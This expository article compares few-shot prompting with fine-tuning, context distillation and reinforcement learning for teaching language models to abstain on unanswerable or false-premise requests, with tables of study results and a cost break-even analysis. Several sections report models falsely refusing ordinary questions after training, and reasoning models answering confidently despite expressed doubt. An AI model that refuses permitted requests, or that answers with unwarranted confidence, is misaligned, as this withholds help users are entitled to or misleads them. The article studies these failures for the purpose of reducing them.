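When a tool changes, a developer can edit a prompt in minutes but would have to retrain a fine-tuned model to update the limits it has learned. In exchange, fine-tuning can draw on thousands of examples, and the developer no longer pays to process examples with every request. Whether fine-tuning is worth its cost depends on how much better the model recognises its limits afterwards and on what else the training changes.

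### The same questions, with both methods

In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the same dataset, FalseQA, which contains 2,365 matched pairs of questions. Twenty annotators wrote questions with false premises, such as "List a software that is developed by Edison", then changed as little as possible to make the premise true, here by replacing Edison with Bill Gates. They also answered the questions with true premises and explained what was wrong with the others. An explanation had to do more than deny the premise. For the Edison question, the annotators explained that Edison was an inventor and not a computer scientist.

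The annotators chose premises that people would easily recognise as false, and models often had the knowledge to reject them. GPT-3 answered that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but correctly answered no when the researchers asked directly whether tigers lay eggs.

For the prompting test, the researchers told four large models to start each reply with "tricky question" or "true question" and then give the reason. The prompt included zero, two or four matched pairs of examples. For the fine-tuning test, they trained smaller models to write the same labels, followed by an explanation or an answer. The best of these was MACAW-11B, a question-answering model about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3. The table's figures for sensible questions are calculated from the other two columns, since half of the test questions were sensible.

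| Model and method | Matched pairs | False premises caught | Sensible questions labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), prompt | 0 | 98.5% | 8% | 53.2% |
| | 2 | 87.9% | 63% | 75.2% |
| | 4 | 90.6% | 61% | 75.8% |
| MACAW-11B, fine-tuned | 32 | 49.0% | 79% | 64.1% |
| | 256 | 81.3% | 77% | 79.2% |
| | 1,187 | 88.8% | 85% | 87.1% |

GPT-3 improved only on the sensible questions. Without examples, it labelled almost every false-premise question tricky but got only 8% of the sensible ones right. Some of those errors were probably replies that contained neither label, so the examples may have helped partly by showing the format. Going from two example pairs to four made almost no difference.

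Fine-tuning MACAW-11B on 32 pairs gave worse results than putting two pairs in GPT-3's prompt. The smaller model overtook GPT-3 between 32 and 256 pairs, then kept improving. A developer with a few dozen examples and access to GPT-3 would have had little reason to fine-tune.

Fine-tuning and prompting were tested on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Hu and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 or try more than four pairs in a prompt. The results of prompting also depended heavily on the model. With four pairs, OPT-66B and the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 scored 52% and 53%, little better than guessing.

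A longer prompt might have narrowed the gap. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) found that fine-tuning did significantly worse than prompting when both used the same pool of examples, about 90,000 tokens long. The paper also cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning needs more examples to match prompting. The comparison did not involve refusals, but it is a reason to try more examples in the prompt before fine-tuning.

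### What the written explanations added

With 32 pairs, the fine-tuned models classified questions significantly more accurately when they also learned to explain the false premises than when they learned the labels alone. These results varied widely between training runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. With all 1,187 pairs, the difference for MACAW-11B was small (87.1% against 86.6%).

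The models wrote the label before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the label on a new question. Explanations must have helped during training, perhaps by showing the model which part of each question was wrong.

A few examples were enough to teach GPT-3 what such an explanation looks like. With two pairs in its prompt, it scored 38 out of 100 for word overlap with the annotators' explanations, the same as MACAW-11B after training on 256 pairs. But word overlap is a weak test of whether an explanation is correct. When asked whether a spider's shell helps it to breathe, the fully trained MACAW-11B correctly labelled the question as tricky, but its explanation was that a spider's shell is not helpful to its breath, which wrongly implies that spiders have shells.

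These models are now several years old. Hu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT, then new, already handled such questions satisfactorily. A developer using a current model would need either method mainly for false premises that are harder to spot.

### Side effects on ordinary requests

Hu and colleagues also tested MACAW-11B on ordinary science questions. It rejected none of them before training on FalseQA, but 23.9% after training on 256 pairs. They reduced this rate by mixing a few ordinary questions into the training data, a technique called replay.

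| Training data | Accuracy on FalseQA | Ordinary questions rejected | Quality of ordinary answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 0.0% | 55 |
| 256 pairs | 79.2% | 23.9% | 24 |
| 256 pairs and 20 ordinary questions | 77.9% | 1.8% | 30 |
| 1,187 pairs | 87.1% | 12.6% | 32 |
| 1,187 pairs and 80 ordinary questions | 86.7% | 1.4% | 49 |

Repeating 20 ordinary questions during training removed most of the false refusals. It improved the quality of the answers much less, as shown in the F1 column, which compares their wording with reference answers. With 256 pairs and replay, the model was less than three points more accurate on FalseQA than GPT-3 with two pairs in its prompt, and its answers to ordinary questions had become much worse. Training on the full dataset gave a better trade-off between accuracy on FalseQA and the quality of ordinary answers, but it required people to write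 the whole dataset.

A prompt can also cause false refusals, but the developer can undo them by deleting it.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained LLaMA2-7b to refuse infeasible tasks. They started with Alpaca, a set of instructions with model responses. About 7.5% of the instructions were for tasks that a text-only model cannot do, but had responses that attempted them. The researchers compared three changes to the data. The first replaced those responses with refusals. The second left them in place and added new infeasible tasks with refusals. The third replaced the same number of responses, chosen at random.

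| Training data | Infeasible tasks refused | Ordinary tasks refused | Responses to ordinary tasks preferred to a reference model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0% | 7.0% | 55% |
| Infeasible tasks' responses replaced | 73.5% | 8.1% | 44% |
| New refusals added | 17.5% | 6.5% | 43% |
| Random responses replaced | 14.0% | 18.4% | 30% |

Adding refusals to the training data had little effect while the data still contained attempts at impossible tasks. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore look for examples that contradict the new ones. Even the best version lost 11 points on ordinary tasks while refusing hardly any more of them, so counting false refusals would have missed most of the decline.

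For comparison, GPT-4o refused 58.5% of the infeasible tasks without this training.

### Growing 20 pairs into thousands of examples

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, but a model can use a few of them as a pattern for more. Deng and colleagues developed a method called Self-Align, in which a model creates its own training data. They wrote 20 matched pairs, five for each of four kinds of unanswerable question, and took 5,568 ordinary questions with answers from existing datasets. The method has four steps:

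1. **Rewriting.** The prompt shows the model five pairs of one kind and asks it to make an ordinary question unanswerable in the same way. One of the handwritten pairs turns "What is the boiling point of water?" into the same question about wood.
2. **Explaining.** A new prompt tells the model what kind of problem the rewritten question has, shows it the original, and asks it to explain why the new question has no definite answer.
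3. **Filtering.** The model rates from 0 to 100 how much the new question and response differ from the original question and answer. The method keeps only pairs that score above 80.
4. **Training.** The researchers fine-tune the model on the remaining questions and explained refusals, then use the improved model to repeat the process.

The second step is easier than recognising an unanswerable question unaided because the prompt already identifies the problem. The filter avoids the same difficulty because a model can notice when a rewrite has changed too little, even if it cannot reliably judge whether the question has an answer. In one failed rewrite, the text still named the player Marion Bartoli beat in the Wimbledon final, so the question about her opponent could still be answered. Asking the model to rate response quality directly worked less well as a filter and lowered performance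 in some tests.

Each round produced between 3,000 and 5,500 training examples. The researchers ran three rounds on four graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. They also tested prompts with five pairs, using the same models and handwritten pairs, so the results are directly comparable. The table adds Self-Align's average F1 scores for recognising unanswerable questions.

| Model and test set | No examples | Five pairs in the prompt | Self-Align |
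|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, QnotA | 54.7 | 54.9 | 67.9 |
| Vicuna 7B, KUQP | 71.6 | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, QnotA | 43.0 | 45.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, KUQP | 33.0 | 41.9 | 73.6 |

The same few pairs were far more useful as the seed of a training set than as examples in a prompt. One exception was Vicuna's score on QnotA's false premises, which fell from 64 without examples to 57 after training. Both models also got better at naming the kind of problem in a question. On QnotA, Vicuna's F1 for this task rose from 12 with the five pairs in its prompt to 44 after training, while Llama 2's rose from 31 to 40.

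GPT-4 compared full replies from Self-Align with those from a prompt containing five examples. It preferred Self-Align's replies 69% and 63% of the time on the two test sets for Vicuna, and 59% and 54% of the time for Llama 2. Self-Align's advantage was therefore smaller for full replies than for recognising requests the model could not fulfil, at least for Llama 2.

These were small models from 2023, and a newer model may gain more from the prompt or need less training. Self-Align's fine-tuning data consists only of unanswerable questions. Given the false refusals in FalseQA, a developer who copies the method should mix in ordinary requests.

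A developer may not need handwritten labels to teach a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to abstain on facts to which it assigns low probability. Across six models, the paper detects no difference between this method and training on labelled data. Repeating the same hard questions without teaching the model to abstain did not reduce invented answers, so extra practice alone does not explain the improvement. The method misses facts that the model gets wrong with high confidence. It also would not help with the calendar assistant, because a model's confidence about facts does not reveal which calendars it can open.

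### Training a prompt's effect into the model

Another approach, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) calls context distillation, uses the few-shot prompt only during training. This avoids the space and computing power that a permanent prompt takes up. The aim is to make the model behave as it does after reading the examples, but fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would teach the wrong thing. For example, a model given the numbers 1 to 63 predicts that 64 comes next, whereas fine-tuning it on that list would make it more likely to write lists of numbers. Fine-tuning on the six calendar examples could similarly make a model more likely to write about budget reviews.

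Context distillation therefore trains a model on its own responses to the prompt. For the calendar assistant, a developer would collect many realistic requests, record the model's replies with the examples in the prompt, and then train the model to give the same replies without the examples. The developer does not have to label the requests, but the model will also learn any mistakes it made with the prompt.

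Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model to perform ten language tasks without their prompts. The prompts contained a task description, two correct examples and two incorrect ones, with explanations. Before training, the model scored 43.4 with the full prompt and 9.0 with only the input, which did not specify the task. After training, it scored 34.7 with only the input, keeping about three-quarters of the prompt's benefit while processing 11.1 times fewer tokens.

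The researchers also trained a model whose prompt kept the examples but dropped the explanations. The model gained more from this training on tasks where the explanations had helped more in the prompt, with a correlation of 0.75. Explanations that don't help a model in a prompt are therefore unlikely to be worth distilling.

A newer version, described in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), uses replies that the model being trained writes without the prompt. A frozen copy that sees the prompt calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word in those replies, and training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. This corrects mistakes the model makes itself, whereas the older method shows it only replies written with the prompt's help.

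On medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68% with no prompt, 72% with an optimised prompt, 75% after the older kind of distillation and 77% after the new kind. Distillation may have worked better than the prompt because it also trained the model on thousands of similar questions. The new method caused less forgetting too. A small model trained with it on a prompt for judging harmful content scored about four points higher on medical questions than one trained with the older method.

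Neither study tested whether distillation preserves a model's ability to decline impossible requests. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) tests abstention, but its model learns from the difference between a strong and a weak teacher rather than from a few-shot prompt. On SQuAD 2.0, its Qwen3 model correctly abstained 71.6% of the time and its Llama model 73.0%, each about two points better than the best competing form of distillation. The method used existing training sets of 8,080 and 16,359 prompts, far more data than a few-shot prompt needs.

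Developers should remove the old prompt once they have trained its effect into a model, a process called distillation. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the prompts back after distillation and found that accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups. The prompt often made the model get questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. Ordinary distillation trains the model only on inputs without the prompt, so nothing keeps its behaviour stable when the prompt returns. Adding a training term that penalised differences between the model's behaviour with and without the prompt reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups. A developer could easily cause this problem, for example by restoring the calendar examples to add one about a new tool.

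### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example replies. The model tries each question several times, a rule scores each reply, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The rule has to score an abstention higher than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a rule that penalises both equally with one that gives an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Under the first rule, abstention quickly fell to almost nothing, because abstaining never scored better than guessing. Under the second, the model continued to abstain.

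*KARL* (2026) reports that the three-way rule can also have the opposite problem, making a model abstain far too much early in training. This happens because many training methods compare a model's replies to the same question, so when every reply is either wrong or an abstention, the abstentions always score higher. Once all the replies are abstentions, they receive the same reward, and the model has no better reply to learn from.

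*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns agents that search for information, makes the reward depend on the question. If the model's adjusted chance of success is *p*, the reward for refusing is 1 − *p*, so answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above one half. A further penalty lowers the reward for refusing when training begins to collapse.

Other rules let developers directly control how cautious the model becomes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. I-CALM uses similar stated payoffs without training.

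Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training, even on questions it got wrong. After training, it abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, which covers little-known facts, and 28% of those in GPQA, which contains difficult science questions. It would have answered most of these incorrectly, and it lost less than 15% of its original accuracy. Training can also reward good reasons for abstaining, as it did for Abstain-R1.

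The mix of training questions is hard to get right. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the small Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions whose answers depend on the date, such as whom the actress Anna Karina was married to in a given year. The model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, but abstained on every question when the share was raised to 50%.

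Their reward may help explain this. A correct abstention earned 1 point, a fully correct answer earned 2, and a wrong answer or false refusal earned 0. With half of the questions unanswerable, a model that always abstained would average 0.5 points, and a weak model might score lower by trying to answer. With 12.4% unanswerable, always abstaining would average only 0.124. The share of unanswerable examples in a few-shot prompt can also shift a model's threshold for abstaining, but a developer can correct a bad mix by editing the prompt, without another training run.

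After reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 43% of the easier questions and 36% of the harder ones, compared with 40% and 30% for GPT-4o. Without special training, the reasoning model o4-mini did slightly better than both, at 44% and 37%. Switching to a better model may be an alternative to training, though a small specialised model is cheaper to run.

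Training also damaged the model's existing ability to decline unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially declined 1,266 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, though it also declined many answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier date questions, it declined only 11 of the 1,531, a drop that a developer testing only date questions would not have noticed.

### What each method costs

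| Item | Few-shot prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing examples | A few matched pairs | Hundreds of pairs, or a few that a model expands |
| Processing a request | The developer pays for the example tokens every time, perhaps at a lower cached rate | No example tokens, but the provider may charge more for a tuned model |
| Delay | The model has to read the examples, unless the provider has cached them | The prompt is shorter |
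| Training | None | Computing time, including failed runs |
| Testing | Correct and false refusals | The same, plus ordinary abilities |
| Change of model or tools | Edit the examples and test again | Update the data, train again and test again |

Writing the examples can cost more than the computing. If a matched pair with explanations takes five minutes to write and the writer earns $40 an hour, 256 pairs cost about $850. The 20 pairs that started Self-Align would cost about $67, although someone should also check a sample of the model's output.

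Caching lets a provider store its processing of a prompt's opening and reuse it only while that opening stays the same, which reduces delay and price. The calendar prompt is well suited to caching because its fixed instructions and examples come before the user's calendar and request. A system that chooses new examples for each request would lose much of the benefit. Caching does not reduce the cost of the explanations in the assistant's replies.

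A business with many separate assistants must also pay for storage. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* notes that the parameters for one fine-tuned task take up much less space than a large cache of examples, but that storing hundreds or thousands of tuned versions, such as one for each user, becomes expensive. A system that uses cached examples can delete them and process them again when needed.

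Developers without access to a model's parameters can fine-tune it only if the provider offers training as a service. They can still reuse prompt examples with a new model, although the tests in earlier sections show that the examples may not have the same effect.

### How many requests it takes to break even

Let *F* be the fixed cost of fine-tuning in dollars, *T* the number of example tokens it removes from each request, *c* the price per token, and *d* any extra charge per request for using the tuned model. Each request then saves *T* · *c* − *d*, and the number of requests needed to recover the fixed cost is

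*N* = *F* / (*T* · *c* − *d*)

If *d* is as large as *T* · *c* or larger, fine-tuning never pays for itself through lower token costs.

Suppose, with prices chosen only for illustration, that fine-tuning costs $500, the examples take up 960 tokens, a million tokens cost $0.30, and the tuned model costs nothing extra. The examples then cost $0.000288 per request, and fine-tuning breaks even after about 1.7 million requests. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

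| Assumption changed | Requests to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 million |
| Tokens cost $3 per million | 170,000 |
| Cached example tokens cost a tenth as much | 17 million |
| The tuned model costs $0.0002 more per request | 5.7 million |
| The tuned model costs $0.0003 more per request | Never |

A small surcharge for using a tuned model matters because it may apply to the whole request, while the saving comes only from leaving out the examples. If the rest of the request is 1,000 tokens long, a surcharge of $0.30 per million tokens adds $0.0003, which cancels the saving.

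The developer also pays the fixed cost again whenever they have to retrain. If that happens once a year, the assistant in the first row needs about 4,800 requests a day to break even. At 2,000 requests a day, breaking even would take almost two and a half years, and by then the developer would probably have changed the model or its tools.

For most assistants, the cost of mistakes will matter more than the cost of tokens. If fine-tuning prevents one $5 mistake in every 10,000 requests, it saves $0.0005 per request, which is more than the examples cost. Adding this to the token saving cuts the break-even point from 1.7 million requests to about 630,000. But if fine-tuning causes one extra $5 mistake in every 10,000 requests, it never breaks even. Before comparing token costs, the developer should measure wrong answers and false refusals for both the prompted and fine-tuned versions on realistic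 requests, and put a price on each kind of mistake.

Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile also depends on how long the training will stay useful. Checking whether a question rests on a false premise is useful whatever tools an assistant has, so training for it could remain valuable for as long as the model is in use. But the rule that the calendar assistant cannot open Priya's calendar could become false as soon as she shares it. A developer with enough requests to justify training could fine-tune the model to check premises and compare requests with its tool list, and keep the list in the prompt.

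## How well does the skill carry over to requests unlike the examples?

A prompt can hold only a few examples, so most requests an assistant receives will differ from all of them. The difference may be in wording, subject or the reason the assistant cannot fulfil the request. The developer may also move the prompt to a new model. Success with one of these changes is weak evidence of success with the others, so each needs its own test. The table uses the calendar assistant, whose examples include a question about whether Priya is free at 4 pm on Friday.

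| What changes | Example | Evidence needed | Evidence so far for few-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Would 4 pm on Friday suit Priya?" | Rephrased versions of both halves of each pair | Good |
| Subject | "Has Priya filed her expenses?" | New pairs with the same obstacle but a different subject | Some, mostly indirect |
| Reason | "Will Thursday's budget review overrun?" | Pairs with an obstacle that neither the examples nor the instructions mention | No direct test |
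| Model | The same requests, sent to a newer model | The same tests on both models, with and without the examples | Plenty, and the effects vary widely |

### New wording and new subjects

Most of the experiments in earlier sections tested models on questions that were not in the prompt, so they give good evidence that examples can affect how models answer new questions of the same kind. The main exception is a sensible request that closely resembles an unanswerable example, like the near-copies that GPT-3 rejected in Sabeti's test.

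There is less evidence about new subjects. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a prompt with one unanswerable example raised the 3B model's refusal rate by 50 percentage points on a test set covering several subjects, so the effect must have extended well beyond that example's subject. But the same prompt did not raise the 7B model's refusal rate.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence from probes trained on the hidden states of six recent open models. The probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on another. They transferred well when both sets lacked information in the same way. AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of maths problems with missing facts, and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of questions about passages. Between maths problems and SQuAD 2.0's passages, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model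 and the direction of transfer.

A probe could rank questions well on a new subject and still have a useless threshold for declining them. The researchers used probes trained on other kinds of question to decide when two of the models should decline. With the threshold chosen during training, the probes declined 94% to 99% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions, although half of each set was answerable. Within each set, they still usually ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones. A one-line instruction to abstain worked better than the probes in all four models compared. A developer who uses a prompt on a new subject should therefore measure false refusals again, even if the model seems to recognise the same obstacle.

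### Is recognising limits one skill or several?

*AbstentionBench*, which researchers at Meta released in June 2025, shows how much abstention depends on the reason a question is unanswerable. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, and the researchers used it to test 20 models. The datasets cover six reasons:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question has a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
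- The answer depends on personal views or experience.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.
- The user's intention is unclear, as when a question does not specify which country it concerns.

The leading models recognised almost every unanswerable question in one set about things nobody knows, but their recall was close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the patient's details. Llama 3.1's average recall was almost the same with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion.

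Training can also make a model better at abstaining for some reasons and worse for another. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B after each stage of Tülu 3, an open training programme. The first two stages raised recall for most reasons but lowered it for questions with missing context, sharply in the first stage. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few such questions. The gains on other reasons did not carry over to this one, so recognising limits is probably not a single skill.

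The researchers then wrote a system prompt that described the situations in which a model should abstain. It raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, but they doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, which they describe as an inability to reason about uncertainty. The result also does not show that a model would recognise a reason to abstain that the prompt did not describe.

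Newer models respond to such instructions too, but by different amounts in different settings. Another paper with the same main title as Kamiński and colleagues', *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), tests models on questions about images and documents. Adding a strongly worded clause about abstaining raised the share of unanswerable questions that each model handled correctly:

| Model | First test set, without → with the clause | Second test set, without → with the clause |
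|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% → 41.5% | 17.0% → 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% → 37.2% | 2.0% → 53.5% |

### A test that holds out one reason

None of these results shows whether examples of one reason help a model to recognise another. A developer could find out by leaving one reason out of the prompt. Suppose the calendar developer has matched pairs for four reasons: a missing tool, a false premise, missing information and an unknowable future. The test has five steps:

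1. Write a prompt with six pairs of examples, two for each reason except the unknowable future.
2. Write a second prompt of the same length, replacing two of those pairs with pairs about the future.
3. Write a third prompt with no examples. Give all three the same instructions, which must not mention predictions or the future.
4. Test each prompt on new pairs such as "Will Thursday's budget review overrun?" and "When should Thursday's budget review end?", and ask the model to rate its confidence that it can fulfil each request.
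5. Repeat the test with each of the other reasons left out in turn.

Suppose AUROC is 0.70 with instructions alone, 0.90 when the examples include requests about the future, and 0.80 when they do not. Then half of the gain carries over to a reason the model has not seen in its examples. If AUROC stays at 0.70 without examples about the future, the other examples did not help the model recognise this obstacle, even if they made it decline more often.

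The answerable and unanswerable questions in a test also need similar wording. Kamiński and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts could separate the two kinds in SelfAware with an AUROC of 0.94. A model could succeed on such a test by recognising a style of question.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether different reasons for being unable to fulfil a request share a signal inside a model. Probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on maths problems with missing facts, which suggests the reasons don't share one. But when the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that they could predict from the words alone, the score rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, and they concluded that the question remains open.

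Nobody appears to have published a hold-out test for few-shot prompts. The closest experiment is in *Semantic Flip* (2026), which adds a small trained classifier, or gate, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decide when the model should decline questions about what a robot has seen on video. *Semantic Flip* created unanswerable cases to train the gate, either by rewriting questions or by erasing the object a question was about from the video. The rewritten questions covered three of the test's five reasons why a question can't be answered.

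| Reason | Covered by the rewritten questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the user's preferences | Yes | 92% |
| Information is unavailable | No | 89% |
| False premise | Yes | 88% |
| Unclear what the user means | Yes | 69% |
| Limits on possible actions | No | 68% |

Recall was only slightly lower for the two reasons left out of training (79%, compared with 83% for the others), but the gate also declined 48% of the answerable questions. Given that rate, 68% recall for one of the left-out reasons is only modest evidence of recognition (*d*′ of about 0.5). The evidence is stronger for the other, unavailable information (*d*′ of about 1.3), but training on videos with erased objects may have taught the gate something very similar. Each reason also had only 36 to 42 test questions.

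The paper also compares two instructions for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Naming the kinds of unanswerable question in the instruction raised recall from 89% to 95%, but it also raised false refusals from 76% to 87%. Since *d*′ hardly changed, the longer instruction mainly made the model more cautious.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, tested transfer between more dissimilar requests, again with training instead of examples. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems, rewarding it most for a correct answer, less for "I don't know" and not at all for a wrong answer. Each problem ended with one of five cues, ranging from encouragement to always attempt an answer to a warning against guessing. The more cautious the cue, the larger the reward for abstaining. On problems from a US mathematics competition, the most cautious cue cut wrong answers from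 79% to 9% and correct ones by only three percentage points.

The researchers then tried the model on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, covering all six reasons. Its average F1 rose from 0.47 with a fairly optimistic cue to 0.68 with the most cautious one, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B. Some of the training seems to have carried over from problems that were too hard to questions with no answer. But 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a program that declined every question would score about 0.62. The benchmark also counts declining an answerable question as a mistake when the question is too hard for the model, although the training had rewarded this.

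### When abstention depends on an instruction

Arora and colleagues kept their cues in the prompt during testing. Removing such a cue can make the behaviour disappear. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on trivia and maths questions. A quarter of the maths questions were unanswerable. A correct answer scored 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.

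In the main experiment, this training raised the share of unanswerable maths problems that Qwen3-4B recognised from 6% to 78%. On SelfAware, whose questions it had not trained on, the share rose from 54% to 93%. These tests contained only unanswerable questions, so some of the gain may come from extra caution.

In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and half did not. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to abstain on unanswerable questions only when the prompt told it to.

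One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens replies a model already produces some of the time. If the model almost never said "I don't know" without the instruction, training on those prompts gave it few or no successful refusals to repeat. Another possible explanation is that the instruction was such an easy cue that the model learned little else. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

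Wang and colleagues' experiment also does not show how far few-shot examples carry over to new kinds of request. The examples are themselves the cue, so removing them from the prompt would naturally remove their effect. Testing whether a model applies them to new requests means keeping them in the prompt and changing the kind of question, which the experiment did not do. Wang and colleagues changed only the prompt. They also describe the experiment only briefly and give no results for answerable questions.

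The result matters more directly to a developer who trains a prompt's effect into a model and then deletes the prompt. The developer should test the model without the prompt before relying on it. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit instruction to admit ignorance in the system prompt, which is also sensible for the calendar assistant.

### Learning from a prompt compared with fine-tuning

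Several experiments have compared whether models generalise further from information in a prompt or from the same information learned through fine-tuning. They covered facts and language tasks, but not abstention.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, with putting the training data in its prompt. One dataset described invented celebrities, for example by giving a person's name and then the film she had directed. After fine-tuning on statements in that order, the model almost never chose the right name when given only the description. With the whole dataset in its prompt, it was right almost every time. The model also did better with the data in its prompt on syllogisms, which required it to combine two statements to reach a third.

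Prompting worked only slightly better than fine-tuning in the test most like leaving one reason a request can't be fulfilled out of the examples. The researchers built a hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names, similar to one in which dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. For some categories, the model learned only which larger category they belonged to and had to infer everything else, which remained hard with either method.

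These prompts contained hundreds or thousands of statements rather than six examples. Still, the results suggest that a model can use a rule in its prompt more flexibly than one it has learned by fine-tuning. An explanation such as "I can read only your calendar" may therefore carry over to more requests than the label "cannot do" alone, because the model can draw conclusions from the explanation.

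Fine-tuning can generalise as well as prompting, or better. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what followed from the training data and added these inferences to the data, fine-tuning on the larger set often beat prompting. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues had earlier compared the two methods in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), using the same models, of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples. They found that fine-tuned models could also generalise well to unfamiliar data, and attributed part of fine-tuning's poor reputation to unequal comparisons.

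### Moving the prompt to a new model

A newer model may be better at most tasks but worse at abstaining. AbstentionBench compares two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the non-reasoning models they were trained from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and reduced it even in maths and science, where it improved accuracy on answerable questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then gave a definite answer.

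Later tests have found similar problems. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on questions from AbstentionBench and maths problems with a missing fact, and told the reasoning models that information might be missing. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were generally better at abstaining. The reasoning models usually identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway.

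Further training can reduce the problem. When the researchers rewarded models for stopping once they had found a gap, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which covers 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for robots, reports that GPT 5.4 models abstained less often at higher reasoning levels. Model size had little effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest abstention rate among the leading models, at 39%.

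The newest models differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra almost never abstained, Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions, Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Some of these abstentions were probably justified, since a model may be unable to answer correctly even when the right choice is listed.

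The researchers then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so every model should have abstained. Abstention rose by only five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points). Astra's *d*′ was still only about 0.3.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol is reluctant to abstain, while Astra abstains much more readily, so a few-shot prompt that corrects Sol could make Astra worse. In earlier experiments, the same examples helped one model and harmed another. None of these follow-ups runs all of AbstentionBench on the newest commercial models, so it is unclear how much of the average fall in abstention after reasoning training remains in them.

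A new model may also be able to answer requests that were labelled unanswerable for an older one, which makes those labels wrong. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used puzzles from a linguistics competition, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. They deleted a sentence that seemed essential, for instance because no other sentence contained a word needed for an answer. Three leading models were clearly told to abstain when information was missing, but they rarely did, and they often still answered correctly. The models may have known the language or inferred the missing word from related forms. Before counting such an answer as a failure to abstain, a developer should check whether the request is still unanswerable for that model.

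### The same limit in a different setting

A request can have the same facts and limit as an example but set a different kind of task. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Okumura gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 six scenarios about organisations that had adopted AI. Each described a correlation but lacked the evidence to show a cause. For example, if employees who use an AI tool perform better, that may be because stronger employees chose to use it.

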